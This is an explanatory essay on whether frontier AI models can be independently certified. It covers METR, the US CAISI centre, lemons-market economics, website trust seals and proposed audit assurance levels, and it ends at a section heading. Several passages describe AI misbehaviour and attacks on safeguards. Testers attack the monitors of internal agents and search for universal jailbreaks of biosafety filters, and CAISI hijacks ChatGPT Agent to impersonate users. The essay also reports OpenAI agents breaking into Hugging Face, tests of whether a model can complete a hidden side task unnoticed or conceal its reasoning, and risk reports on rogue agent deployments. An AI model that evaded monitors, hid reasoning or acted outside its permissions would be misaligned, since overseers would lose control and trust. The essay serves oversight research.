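# Independent certification of AI models: voluntary, community-standard and legally required schemes

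## What certification means, and who examines AI models now

Certification is a formal statement by an outside body that a product, or the company behind it, meets a stated standard. Buyers, insurers and officials can rely on the statement without repeating the tests. Electrical goods, aircraft and medical devices all undergo some form of certification. For artificial intelligence, someone other than the developer (the company that trains a model and decides whether to use or release it) would examine the model or the developer's conduct and judge whether it meets the standard. Most proposals concern frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models of their time.

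Two American organisations are often named as bodies that already certify AI models or could do so. METR is a nonprofit research group that tests advanced AI systems, and the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) is the federal government's measurement agency. Both examine models, in some cases before release, and produce measurements, research findings and opinions. As of November 2026 neither issues certificates for AI models, so a METR report does not mean that a model has passed.

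The wider field is not much further along. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026), a long proposal with authors from more than two dozen organisations, states that auditing of frontier developers in the full sense it describes "does not yet exist". Its survey of current practice stops at December 2025. Since then, outside examiners have gained a good deal of access to the leading developers, but nobody has yet used that access to issue certificates of the kind the proposal describes.

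### Five terms and a kettle

An evaluation measures something without judging whether the result is acceptable. A laboratory evaluating a company's electric kettle, for example, might boil it dry forty times and record how hot the handle gets. An evaluation of an AI model measures what the model can do, what it tends to do, or what a determined user can make it do. A typical example is DualChem, a set of 600 chemistry questions that the company Scale AI built in partnership with NIST. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* reported that Scale ran about 30 frontier models on it and that the best reached roughly 67% accuracy. That score doesn't establish how much chemistry ability a model should be allowed to have.

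An audit is a systematic, evidence-based check of whether claims are true or a standard is met. For a kettle, an auditor visits the factory, reviews the test records and confirms that the thermostat in the shipped product is the one in the drawings. For an AI developer, an auditor might check how much computing power went into training, or whether a promised safeguard is running. Even a thorough audit can end with detailed findings but no pass-or-fail verdict.

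Certification is a yes-or-no decision on whether a product meets a named standard. The laboratory states that the kettle meets a safety standard and lets the maker print a mark on the base, so shoppers don't need to know the test results. In accreditation, a separate body examines the laboratory and finds it competent and independent enough to do this work. Licensing is permission from the state. A government might forbid anyone to sell a kettle, or to run a kettle-testing laboratory, without a licence.

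The last two are distinct from certification but easy to confuse with it, because a law can make a certificate a condition for a licence. A kettle can carry a safety mark in a country with no licensing rule, and makers will pay for the mark if customers avoid products without it. Brundage and colleagues cite Underwriters Laboratories, the American product-testing organisation, as the standard example of a certifier that companies use voluntarily for that reason.

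Checks also differ by who does them. If the kettle's maker tests it, that is a first-party check. If a department store tests it before deciding whether to stock it, that is a second-party check, because the store is a customer. A laboratory with no part in the sale performs a third-party check, which certification in the sense used here requires. With AI models, the developer's own published test results are first-party evidence, and a hospital that tries out a model before buying it is doing a second-party check. METR is a third party. OpenAI and Anthropic have also tested each other's models, which is harder to classify. A rival is neither maker nor customer, so it formally counts as a third party, but it has a stake in the results. An examiner is any body outside the developer that tests its models or checks its conduct, whether or not it issues a verdict.

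### METR

METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research) began as ARC Evals, a team inside the Alignment Research Center (ARC), which the former OpenAI researcher Paul Christiano ran. Beth Barnes, who had worked at DeepMind and OpenAI, joined to lead the team and still heads METR, according to El Destape's *Revelan quiénes integran METR, la organización propuesta por Anthropic*. The group announced in September 2023 that it would leave ARC and took its present name that December, according to METR's *Updates*.

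METR studies AI agents, systems that carry out tasks of many steps on a computer with little human help. It says it aims to find out whether developers "are on track to lose control of them". For most of its history, it did this by measuring what agents can do, from small code edits to fully autonomous AI research. Its best-known measure is the length of task an agent can complete on its own, counted in the time a human would need for the same task. More recently, METR has also studied whether agents might take actions that no human intended, and whether anyone would notice and be able to stop them. Donations provide most of its funding, and it accepts no money from AI companies, though it does use free access to their models.

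METR has denied being an auditor. In March 2023 METR, then called ARC Evals, published on its work with GPT-4 and Claude, and outsiders began calling that work an audit. METR answered that the work had consisted of informal pilots and research collaborations that gave the public no meaningful oversight. The work was done under nondisclosure agreements, so METR had neither the right nor the responsibility to tell outsiders what it found. Nobody had formally agreed that the findings would affect the decision to release. METR's access was also too limited. For GPT-4, the team saw several earlier versions but never the final one, which could handle longer texts and solved problems better. The team also couldn't fine-tune the model, that is, train it a little further to see what abilities would emerge. OpenAI acknowledged at the time that a reliable judgment would require both the final version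 and fine-tuning.

METR had tested a few early versions of models, couldn't inspect their internals, and had agreed to keep what it learned confidential. This was not enough to justify certifying the models, and METR was right to say so.

METR's *Featured Research* lists evaluations running from GPT-4 to Claude Opus 5.5 in September 2026, and labels each one either as a partnership with the developer or as done without company involvement, as with the Chinese models from DeepSeek and Qwen. By late 2025 the emphasis was moving from single models to whole companies, and METR (2025) announced periodic assessments of each company's risk of losing control of its systems. The first major result was METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), which assessed whether AI agents inside the participating companies had the means, motive and opportunity to start a "rogue deployment",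 a group of agents running without human knowledge or permission. METR designed the exercise to be repeated regularly, independent of product releases.

The other work of 2026 looks more like inspection than research. METR staff spent three weeks attacking the systems Anthropic uses to monitor its internal agents, and later did the same at OpenAI with a colleague from Redwood Research. METR also investigated the break-in by OpenAI agents at Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models* reported that six METR employees received office space and internal access at Anthropic in October.

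METR comes closest to giving a verdict in its reviews of developers' risk reports. In May 2026, METR (2026) reviewed the section of an Anthropic report that argues about the catastrophic risk from Claude Opus 4.6, or a weaker Anthropic model, automating research and development. METR published an original review, then an updated one covering changes it expected Anthropic to make, and promised a further update if the final text differed in ways that mattered to its opinions. Its opinion therefore applies to the argument in a particular version of the report. Judging whether Anthropic's reasoning is sound is different from testing a model against a standard that somebody else wrote.

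It is debatable whether such a review counts as an audit. Brundage and colleagues list METR's 2025 review of an Anthropic report on sabotage risk among the first audits at AAL-1, the lowest of four AI Assurance Levels they propose for how much confidence an audit gives. They also say that frontier AI auditing does not exist yet, but the full version they want covers whole organisations and requires much deeper access. Three of the paper's listed authors work at METR, so the judgment is not entirely independent. The label still seems fair, because a qualified outsider checked a developer's claims against evidence and published its conclusions, which is more than METR could do with GPT-4. Even if this counts as auditing, METR does not certify models.

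It is unclear whether people would accept METR as a certifier if it wanted the job. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has proposed a central role for METR in outside oversight. El Destape reports that David Sacks, a technology adviser to the Trump administration, publicly questioned METR's ties to people and investors around Anthropic. Several METR staff used to work at the companies it examines.

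### NIST and its AI centre

NIST is part of the US Department of Commerce and, by its own count, has worked on measurement for more than 120 years. Its AI work consists of research, measurement methods for testing, and voluntary standards and guidelines. Almost everything it publishes on AI includes the word "voluntary". In July 2026 it launched a programme to grade how well models perform in selected areas (Kelley, 2026, *NIST unveils new AI evaluation platform*). Although the programme grades models, it is a form of evaluation, not certification.

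The part of NIST that tests frontier models has had three names since 2023. The Biden administration set it up that year as the AI Safety Institute, and the Trump administration renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in June 2025. By late October 2026 it had become the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). The agreements and assessments it is known for carry the name CAISI.

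According to NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, the center's mandate is to be industry's main point of contact in the government for testing and joint research. It signs voluntary agreements with developers and leads unclassified evaluations of abilities that could threaten national security, chiefly in cyberattack, biology and chemical weapons. It also assesses foreign models, including for hidden backdoors, and helps industry write voluntary standards. Its duties include guarding American technology against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" abroad, which seems hard to reconcile with judging that technology neutrally.

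By May 2026 the centre had completed more than 40 evaluations, some on unreleased models, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. All five major American frontier developers had joined by then. Developers often hand over versions with the safeguards weakened or removed, so that testers can measure a model's underlying ability instead of its tendency to refuse. NIST reports "voluntary product improvements" as a result, and Brundage and colleagues credit the American and British government testers with finding problems that developers fixed before release.

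The centre's mandate does not let it certify a model, license a developer or delay a release. Tom's Hardware noted in *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models* that in May 2026 the centre lacked permanent legal standing because bills to write it into law had not passed. Hatheway (2026), in *The White House Wants to Vet AI Models*, objected that a body which calls itself industry's contact point is not an independent evaluator, however rigorous its security tests may be. A more basic obstacle to certification is that outsiders mostly can't see the results. In June, Hsiao (2026), in *Trump administration reportedly halts public AI capability reports amid national security push*, relayed reports that the administration had told the centre to stop publishing on the abilities of leading models. In November, the Associated Press reported in *Staff at the US center for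 AI safety* that the centre had stopped publishing its research and had no permanent leader. Two unnamed former officials told the agency that the centre's staff had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office.

The centre's web page does carry an assessment of GLM-5.2, a Chinese model released on June 16, after the reported order. But a buyer who wants to know about an American model learns very little from an unpublished test.

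The closest thing to a formal federal verdict on a frontier model is a designation by the director of the National Security Agency. Under Executive Order 14409, signed in June 2026, the director sets a classified threshold for cyber ability and decides which models cross it. Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) explains that the government then asks participating developers for up to 30 days' access before the first release to selected partners. Participation is voluntary. The designation is closer to a warning than a safety certification, since it marks a model as powerful enough to worry about. Outsiders cannot check it. As of September, the White House had not released the testing framework it finalised in August, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026).

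Like CAISI, the UK AI Security Institute is a government body that tests frontier models before release. Apollo Research is best known for testing whether models deceive the people who use or oversee them. Transluce is a nonprofit laboratory that builds tools for inspecting how models behave. CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026) groups Apollo and Transluce with METR as small organisations that have mainly assessed models and flagged bad behaviour, and that the industry has suddenly come to rely on.

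### Three ways to bring an examination about

Voluntary, community-standard and legally required examinations differ in what happens to a developer that refuses to let anyone examine its model. Each could in principle end in a certificate.

In a voluntary scheme, an examination happens because the developer and the examiner agreed to it and negotiated its terms. A developer breaks no rule by refusing or by not renewing the agreement. METR's partnerships and CAISI's testing both work this way today.

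In the community-standard model, a profession or an industry maintains the rules, and buyers, insurers, peers or reputation enforce them. A kettle maker without a safety mark breaks no law, but may struggle to get its kettles into shops. AI has the beginnings of such rules. METR's *Careers* page mentions contributions to two standards for evaluation methods, STREAM and AEF-1. For the model to work, customers or insurers must also turn away developers who ignore the standards.

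Under a legally required scheme, a statute or regulator makes the examination compulsory and penalises those who go without it. The law may require only a regular audit while sales continue. The strictest form is pre-release approval, which bars a product from sale until an examiner or agency has passed it. The United States adopted that rule for medicines after a 1937 disaster involving the drug sulfanilamide killed more than 100 people.

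Real schemes mix the three types. In financial auditing, public authorities set the rules and private firms do the examining. Brundage and colleagues want a similar system for AI, "predominantly private in execution but publicly overseen". The federal cyber threshold is a government standard that applies only to developers who choose to take part. In September 2026 President Trump presented a voluntary accord that encourages AI companies to work with an outside auditor or evaluator.

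## Why a developer's own word may not be enough

An outside auditor is worth having only if it adds something to the developer's own account. Large developers already test their models before release, and some publish long reports on the results. They also know their models better than any outsider could. People who still want outside audits give several reasons, some better than others.

One reason is that outsiders see very little of what the developer knows. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) describes "systemic opacity" across the industry, with gaps in what companies disclose about training data, security practices and testing before release. Brundage and colleagues add that published test scores rarely come with the exact conditions of the test, and that readers can't tell whether the developer softened or left out bad results. On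 its own, this lack of information is an argument for making developers publish more, which is also where the California report starts.

The developer also profits from a favourable finding, since it can lose a product over an unfavourable one. That motive doesn't prove its findings are wrong, but METR's May 2026 review of Anthropic's case on automated research and development gives better evidence that a developer's word may not be enough. METR, which had seen non-public material, concluded that Anthropic had not adequately supported its claim that the catastrophic risk was very low. The risk may still be low, and Anthropic may have argued in good faith, since people tend to overrate their own reasoning. Anthropic cooperated with the review, but a developer with more to hide would not, so there would be no similar record of problems with its case.

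Confidentiality is a stronger reason, because publishing more can't solve it. A full description of how a company protects its model against misuse would help people get past the safeguards. When METR (2025) reviewed an Anthropic report on sabotage risk, it read drafts with and without the redactions and obtained further evidence in writing and in conversation. It judged the redactions justified on balance, and both the report and the review went through several revisions. METR (2026) also read the unredacted version of a later report on Claude Opus 4.6. Such a review can tell the public whether the hidden passages support the argument, but readers still can't see the evidence and must trust METR instead of Anthropic. That is an improvement only if the reviewer has less to gain from a good result than the developer does, and fees or the fear of losing access can give the reviewer a stake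 in the result.

Finally, an examiner who works with several developers can compare them. For its 2026 risk report, METR put Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI through the same process, with access to non-public information. The Decoder reported that the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) ran OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Anthropic's Claude Mythos through the same simulated cyberattacks. Neither could complete a seven-step attack on an industrial control system, and both got stuck on the ordinary IT steps that came before it. The companies could not have established that by each running a different test. Still, anyone can give the same questions to two public models, so an examiner with special access is needed only for what the public can't reach. The comparison also leaves out any developer that doesn't take part.

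### The market for lemons

*The Market for “Lemons”* (Akerlof, 1970) gives economists' standard account of what happens when sellers know more than buyers. Its example is second-hand cars, "lemon" being American slang for a bad one. Quality is spread evenly from 0 to 2. Owners value a car at its quality and buyers at one and a half times that, so every sale could leave both sides better off. But at any price *p*, only owners whose cars are worth less than *p* to them will sell. The average car on offer is then worth *p*/2 to its owner and three quarters of *p* to a buyer. Buyers therefore won't pay *p*, whatever *p* is, and no cars are sold.

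In a simple example, half of AI developers are careful, and their models cost 80 to make and are worth 100 to buyers. The other half are careless, and their models cost 30 and are worth 40. Buyers who can't tell them apart will pay the average value, 70. The careful developers would lose 10 on every sale at that price, so they leave the market. Buyers work this out and the price drops to 40. The careless developers still make a profit of 10 on each sale, but the gain of 20 on each careful developer's model is lost.

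Suppose an examiner offers a certificate that costs 10. If the examiner never makes a mistake, a certified model sells for 100 and the careful developers come back, with a profit of 10 after the fee. But suppose all the careless developers apply as well, and a share *f* of them get false passes, which are favourable verdicts on models that don't meet the standard. For every careful model with a certificate there are then *f* careless ones, so buyers value a certified model at (100 + 40*f*)/(1 + *f*). The careful developers need at least 90 to cover their costs and the fee, so they will stay only if *f* is at most 20%.

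| Share of careless developers that pass | Value of a certified model | Careful developer's profit |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 100 | 10 |
| 10% | 94.5 | 4.5 |
| 20% | 90 | 0 |
| 50% | 80 | −10 |
| 100% | 70 | −20 |

At 50%, the certificate is still informative, because two thirds of certified models come from careful developers, compared with half of all models. But careful developers leave the market anyway, so an informative certificate may not be enough to keep them.

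The limit depends on the other numbers. If only a quarter of developers are careful, the examiner can let through no more than about 7% of the careless ones. If the certificate costs 20, it can let none through. These limits assume that every careless developer applies, which is pessimistic. An applicant that fails loses 10, so a careless developer with less than a one in six chance of passing would expect to lose money by applying, even if a certified model sold for the full 100. A strict examiner therefore deters some careless developers from applying.

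Careful developers can't show that they are careful just by saying so, because careless ones can say it too. Proof would distinguish them. *Certification Design with Common Values* (Asseyer and Weksler, 2024) recounts a classic argument that if all sellers know their quality and can prove it for free, the best will do so, then the next best, until only the worst stay silent. The argument fails when some sellers don't know their own quality, since a seller with a bad result can hide among those that have none. This could happen with AI, because outsiders can't tell a developer that never ran a test from one that ran it and withheld the result.

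The lemons story doesn't fit every aspect of AI. Customers can try a model before they commit to it, and they soon notice if it writes bad code. Well-known developers also have reputations to protect. The story fits much better for qualities that customers can't easily check, such as whether a safeguard would hold against a skilled attacker or what a model does inside the company that built it.

It also leaves out everyone who isn't a buyer. If a careless model helps a criminal attack a hospital, the hospital suffers the damage, and the price of the model stays at 40. Even a perfect certificate wouldn't stop the careless half from selling uncertified models at that price. If each of those sales does 15 of damage to strangers while the buyer and seller together gain only 10, it does more harm than good but still goes ahead. Certificates that buyers pay for protect buyers, but many of the worst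 fears about AI concern harm to other people.

### Faults that outside testers found

OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI to build more secure AI* (2025) describes how UK AISI attacked the company's safeguards against biological misuse, starting in May 2025 and continuing through the launches of ChatGPT Agent in July and GPT-5 in August. ChatGPT Agent operates a computer on the user's behalf. The testers were looking for universal jailbreaks, methods that defeat a safeguard across a range of forbidden requests. OpenAI gave them unreleased prototypes, model variants with some guardrails removed, and the written reasoning of the models that monitor for misuse. It also switched off the system that bans suspicious accounts. When the testers broke a safeguard, OpenAI strengthened it and the testers tried again.

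UK AISI wrote more than a dozen detailed reports of weaknesses. OpenAI responded to some by changing the product and to others by retraining the filters that catch dangerous content. One set of faults had let malicious material in or out without triggering moderation. By the end, a universal attack required sophisticated techniques and set off so many warnings that OpenAI would probably have noticed and banned a real attacker.

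Because this work ran through both launches, some of the fixes may have come after release. VentureBeat is more definite about ChatGPT Agent, reporting that 16 researchers recruited for their biosafety expertise submitted 110 attacks, that 16 of these exceeded OpenAI's internal risk thresholds, and that engineers deployed fixes before launch. For GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, OpenAI again describes repairs after jailbreak testing, but it doesn't separate internal from external testing, so it is unclear how much outside testers contributed. OpenAI also checks new models against jailbreaks from earlier rounds, so past discoveries can help it test later models.

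CAISI, the American government centre, also had early access to ChatGPT Agent, but found two security holes in it after release. Its testers at first thought the holes were useless to an attacker. They then combined the holes with a method of hijacking the AI agent, and the attack worked about half the time. An attacker could have taken over the computer systems the agent was using and impersonated the user on websites where the user had logged in. OpenAI fixed the holes within one business day, but a certificate issued at launch would have covered a product that still had them.

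Most of this comes from OpenAI, which had good reason to pick flattering examples, though UK AISI welcomed the published accounts, which is some corroboration. It seems safe to conclude that skilled outsiders with deep access find faults that a capable developer has missed. In the lemons story, the examiner only passes on what the seller already knows, but here the examiners found things that OpenAI didn't know. However, none of this work ended in a certificate, and outside testing can be valuable even if certification is a bad idea.

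### When a seal misleads

People who trust a certificate may stop checking for themselves, so a wrong certificate can leave them worse off than having none. This is the objection of false reassurance, and some of the best evidence for it comes from websites.

In the 2000s, many websites displayed "trust" seals bought from private certifiers, the best known of which was TRUSTe. Edelman (2009), in *Adverse Selection in Online “Trust” Certifications*, checked whether sites with seals deserved more trust by looking up SiteAdvisor's ratings of about half a million of the most popular sites. SiteAdvisor was a company that tested websites automatically. It signed up to each site with a fresh email address and counted the junk mail, and it installed the programs that sites offered and scanned for spyware.

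Of 924 sites with a TRUSTe seal, 50 (5.4%) were untrustworthy, compared with 13,148 (2.5%) of the 528,457 sites without one. A visitor who knew nothing else about a site should have trusted it less on seeing the seal. The gap remained when Edelman controlled for a site's traffic and type, and when he looked only at sites with sign-up forms or downloads, where more can go wrong.

Edelman's explanation is that bad sites had the most to gain from a seal, and TRUSTe did little to keep them out. It relied heavily on what applicants said about themselves and had revoked two certificates in ten years. From 2003 it received 3,416 complaints and decided that none required a member to change anything. The share of untrustworthy members also grew, from none of the 28 members in January 1998 to 3.4% of the 1,554 members in January 2006, by SiteAdvisor's later ratings. He suggests that users were slow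 to learn, so later members benefited from the reputation of respectable early ones.

TRUSTe (2006) disputed an earlier version of the study. It said that its standards concerned privacy, that 12% of applicants failed to earn a seal, and that every site that succeeded had to change something first. The point about privacy has some force, because SiteAdvisor penalised sites for things that TRUSTe's rules allowed, such as sending hundreds of emails a week. But Edelman gave a good reply, which was that ordinary users took the seal as a sign of good conduct in general. Edelman also sat on SiteAdvisor's advisory board, as he disclosed. The 12% figure is less persuasive, because it means little unless we know how many applicants deserved rejection.

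The same misunderstanding is likely with AI. Outsiders called METR's early pilots audits even though METR had not promised audits. If an examiner certified a model's defences against cyber misuse, many people would take this to mean that the model was safe, and the developer might encourage them. California assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan warned in Jefferson Public Radio's *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure* that companies may test models to reassure the public rather than to find problems. She thinks strong legal requirements can prevent this. Matt O'Shaughnessy of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital rights group, replied that organisations tend to do the minimum when they undergo an assessment only to satisfy a law.

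One reply to the charge is that TRUSTe was simply a bad certifier. A competing seal, BBBOnLine, checked its applicants in more detail, and only 3 of its 287 sites in Edelman's sample (about 1%) were untrustworthy. With so few cases, the advantage over ordinary sites was not statistically significant. The checking was also slow. BBBOnLine built up a backlog, reported only 631 certificates, and later closed the programme to new applicants. Slow checking would matter less for frontier AI, which has few developers, although each examination would be far harder than inspecting a website.

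Brundage and colleagues would instead make the verdict harder to misread. They want every audit to state its level of assurance and the assumptions behind it, and to lapse automatically when a key assumption no longer holds. This would help an insurer or a government department that reads the document, but would do much less for someone who sees only a badge on a website.

### How little a certifier may reveal

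TRUSTe was lax, but even a competent certifier may prefer to reveal little. Lizzeri (1999), in *Information revelation and certification intermediaries*, modelled a monopoly certifier that can discover a seller's quality and choose how much to reveal. In a range of settings, the certifier does best by announcing only whether quality exceeds some minimal standard, and it still captures a large share of the gains from trade.

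Suppose AI developers have already spent their money on training and will sell at any price, and a certifier gives a certificate to everyone who pays. Buyers assume that anyone without one is careless and offer 40, while a certified model fetches the average of 70. Every developer, careful or not, will therefore pay up to 30 for the certificate, and the certifier can collect that amount from each of them while telling buyers nothing about who was careful. If careful developers still have to decide whether to spend their 80, the certifier must reveal enough to keep them in business. Pollrich and Strausz (2023), in *On the (Ir)Relevance of Fee Structures in Certification*, quote Lizzeri's summary that the intermediary reveals "only the minimal amount necessary to induce efficient trading behavior".

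This result depends on its assumptions. Lizzeri also shows that competition between certifiers can lead to full disclosure, though competing certifiers might instead win customers by being lenient. He assumes that sellers know the quality of their products, but AI developers often don't. When sellers don't initially know their quality, Asseyer and Weksler find that a profit-seeking certifier offers an informative test but sets the fee so high that only some sellers take it. Sellers who get a bad result can then hide it and pass as untested.

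A certifier that reports only pass or fail may be serving the public rather than itself. *Coarse Grades* (Harbaugh and Rasmusen, 2014) models a certifier that wants only to inform the public but can't force anyone to apply. Quality runs evenly from 0 to 1, and applying costs *c*. With exact grades, a firm of quality *x* gets *x* − *c* if it applies. If it stays out, buyers assume its quality is the average of the firms below it, *x*/2. Only firms above 2*c* apply, so at a cost of 0.4 just the top fifth do. A pass/fail grade with a pass mark of 0.5 brings in the top half, because middling firms gain from sharing a grade with excellent ones. Buyers' average squared error in estimating quality falls by about half. Real labels fit this pattern. Of the 174 voluntary labels in the paper's data, 5 gave fine grades, while all 5 compulsory labels did.

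A voluntary AI certificate would face the same trade-off between detail and participation. But Harbaugh and Rasmusen exclude from their analysis products that should fail because of a single defect, such as a hazardous chemical. A model that gives usable help with a biological weapon is surely closer to a product with a hazardous chemical than to one of middling quality.

Creane, Jeitschko and Sim show that even accurate certification may cause the market for uncertified goods to collapse and leave society worse off. In AI, this would probably hurt honest developers who can't afford the examination.

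### Is the science ready?

The objection to certification that worries specialists most is that nobody knows how to test frontier models well enough. Supporters of outside examination concede much of this. Bommasani and colleagues write that AI lacks a rigorous science of evaluation. Brundage and colleagues say the upper two of their four assurance levels aren't yet feasible, and only at the highest could an auditor rule out serious deception by the company. They add that a correct conclusion can become misleading within days or weeks as the system changes. An examiner may not know whether its false-pass rate, the share of bad models its tests miss, is 5% or 50%, and in the lemons example that difference determines whether the certificate works.

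One answer is that developers release models on the strength of the same immature tests, so refusing outside examination leaves everybody relying on weak evidence from an interested party. This is true, but it justifies outside examination, not a certificate. Another answer is that the science will improve only if people do the work, which is why the California report favours policies that generate evidence. This too supports examining models now and certifying them later.

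Many useful questions can be answered without new science. An examiner can check whether the monitoring software is running, who has access to the model's files, and whether the company followed its safety framework (its published rules for finding and limiting severe risks). Accountants and security inspectors already do similar work in other fields. An examiner could certify that a named safeguard was operating on a certain date, with the certificate expiring when the model changes. Nobody can yet give a comparable guarantee that a frontier model is safe.

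## How an examination becomes a verdict

Even for a narrow certificate, such as one for a single safeguard, the examiner has to choose what to examine, settle on a claim to test, get access, find out what the model can do, attack its safeguards, weigh the results and write up the findings. Early mistakes are the hardest to repair, because a careful test of the wrong thing still leads to a wrong verdict.

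### Choosing what to examine

Certifying "a model" can involve examining the model itself, the product built around it or the whole company behind the product, and a finding about one may not hold for the others. The model is a file of numbers that does nothing until somebody runs it. Customers use the product, in which the developer has added instructions, filters, tools and monitoring to the model. The company usually has other models too, some of which the public never sees.

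Brundage and colleagues use the term "abstraction error" for a conclusion about the whole that rests on a correct finding about one part. In one of their examples, a company guards its public service well but protects the model's files badly, so a thief who copies the files can run the model without any of the filters the examiner tested. Similarly, a model that refuses dangerous requests in a chat window may help with them once someone connects it to software that lets it work alone for hours. A model with alarming abilities may also be fairly harmless behind good controls.

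An examiner can also easily miss a riskier model by examining the best-known one. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) covers a system called Model 2, which The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* describes as an unreleased internal model. An examiner who looked only at products on sale would not have found it.

For these reasons, Brundage and colleagues want examiners to focus mainly on the company. That makes sense for a government worried about what AI agents might do inside a developer's own systems. It is less useful to a hospital buying a chatbot, which needs an assessment of that chatbot with the settings it will use. Companies also change over time. When METR examined four developers for its first risk report, it tied the assessment to the period from February 16 to March 16, 2026.

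### Fixing the claim

The examiner then needs a claim that the evidence could contradict. "This filter stops at least 99% of the requests in this test set" works if the test set is good, while "This model is safe" is too vague. A statute or an industry standard can supply the claim, but Brundage and colleagues say that no criteria for frontier AI are yet both detailed enough and widely accepted. In practice, examiners often judge claims that the developer wrote.

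Those claims can be vague, and without a pass mark a developer can call almost any result reassuring. In 2025 Anthropic argued that its model Claude Opus 4 could not reliably hide its reasoning on complex tasks. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) asks how complex the tasks must be and suggests stating the limit as a task length. A later Anthropic report argued that Claude Opus 4.6 was unlikely to have dangerous goals. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) points out that Anthropic never said how much misbehaviour, or what kind, would count against this claim.

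An examiner may also be tempted to choose criteria that fit the results. Brundage and colleagues recommend pre-registration, a practice from the sciences in which researchers write down their questions, measures and criteria for success before they see any results. They also want examiners to choose their own methods, because a developer that picks the tests can pick ones it expects to pass.

The standard can also change between examinations. Anthropic's list of changes since its previous report includes updated thresholds for automated AI research and for novel biological and chemical weapons. Revising a threshold may be reasonable as the science improves, but two favourable verdicts six months apart may then mean different things, and a reader who sees only the verdicts can't tell whether they do.

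### Access and the four assurance levels

Reviewers of the same document can have very different levels of access. In autumn 2026 METR reviewed two sections of Anthropic's August report. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, worked only from the report's text and called their review relatively lightweight. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) drew on a private version of the report and extensive internal data. Someone who has only the text can judge whether an argument is coherent, but will probably miss a damaging fact that the developer left out.

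Brundage and colleagues propose AI Assurance Levels (AALs) to tell readers about such differences. Each higher level requires more time and access, and the auditor has to take less on trust.

| Level | Time | Access | What the auditor takes on trust | What the audit can detect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | A few weeks to a few months | Several versions of the model, run remotely, with filters on or off; a few internal documents | Most of what the company says | Dangerous abilities that standard tests bring out; glaring gaps between policies and documents |
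| AAL-2, moderate | Months at least | Some of the model's internals; safety documents, decision records, past incidents; staff interviews | That the sampled areas are typical and the company isn't actively deceiving the auditor | Negligence; cherry-picked test results; gaps between policy and practice in the areas examined |
| AAL-3, high | Several years | Full access to all models; records of computing use; any person, system or decision | That the monitoring works and at least one auditor is honest and competent | Most concealment; large training runs that the company did not disclose |
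| AAL-4, very high | Continuous | Tamper-evident records, tests of the hardware, unannounced inspections | That nobody has an entirely new method of evasion or an unknown way to break well-studied cryptography | Deliberate deception, including fairly small hidden training runs |

After three weeks of testing at AAL-1, an auditor might report finding no evidence that a system can reliably help with novel cyberattacks. At AAL-2, the auditor could add that it had repeated the company's own tests and confirmed that the company followed its release procedure. It also checks that the model it tested is the one customers use. An auditor at AAL-1 may have to take the company's word for that, and some professions would not call the work an audit.

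Brundage and colleagues consider AAL-1 achievable now. In January 2026 they expected AAL-2 to become feasible by the middle of the year if developers and auditors invested in protecting trade secrets and standardising their methods. They think AAL-3 might be possible in early 2027 and AAL-4 in late 2027, but only if large investments begin soon, and they call both dates uncertain. They recommend AAL-1 as the minimum for frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading developers. They roughly estimate that an AAL-1 audit would cost $300,000 to $600,000, an AAL-2 audit $1 million or more, and audits at higher levels several million dollars a year.

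METR's autumn 2026 investigation of automated research at Anthropic suggests that something like AAL-2 is achievable. According to The Indian Express, the investigation lasted 11 weeks and included interviews with staff. In ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish says METR also saw test scores for unreleased models. However, the investigation examined one question at one company, and a full AAL-2 audit would also have to cover matters such as security and misuse.

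The levels on this scale describe how sure the auditor is, not how safe the company is. An auditor could conclude with high assurance that a company's safeguards are terrible. If developers ever advertise their audits, customers would learn very little from a badge reading "AAL-3" without the auditor's conclusion beside it.

More access also doesn't help if the developer can watch the examination and then train its next model on the questions, deliberately or by accident. Brundage and colleagues therefore want examiners to work in secure computing environments that the developer can't observe, and developers to promise not to keep or train on the test material. The examiner can also plant distinctive text among the questions and check later whether a new model has learned it. They say that if a developer refuses access without a good reason, the examiner should count the refusal against it,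 as financial auditors do.

### Drawing out the model's full ability

A model's score depends partly on how hard the examiner tries. To bring out the model's abilities, the examiner can give it better instructions, more time, useful tools or many attempts at each task, and can train it a little further. Specialists call this elicitation. If the examiner does none of this, a more patient criminal may get much more out of the model.

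Anthropic maintained that Claude Opus 4 often made clear errors on tasks requiring more than tens of minutes of independent work. In its 2025 review, METR thought it plausible that the model could reliably do hour-long software tasks in a very expensive set-up, such as running it a thousand times and taking a vote among the answers. METR didn't regard this as a serious danger, since the method would be costly and impractical, but the expense offers less protection as costs fall.

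It is hard for evaluators to know when they have found the best a model can do. Anthropic tested whether Claude Opus 4.6 could finish a suspicious side task during ordinary work without attracting attention, and described the score as roughly the best the model could do. METR expected that further training could raise the score. Anthropic then told METR privately that the experiment had methodological problems and that the true score was probably lower. The published figure could therefore have been too high or too low, and outside readers had no way to find out.

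### How a scoring rule moved a result

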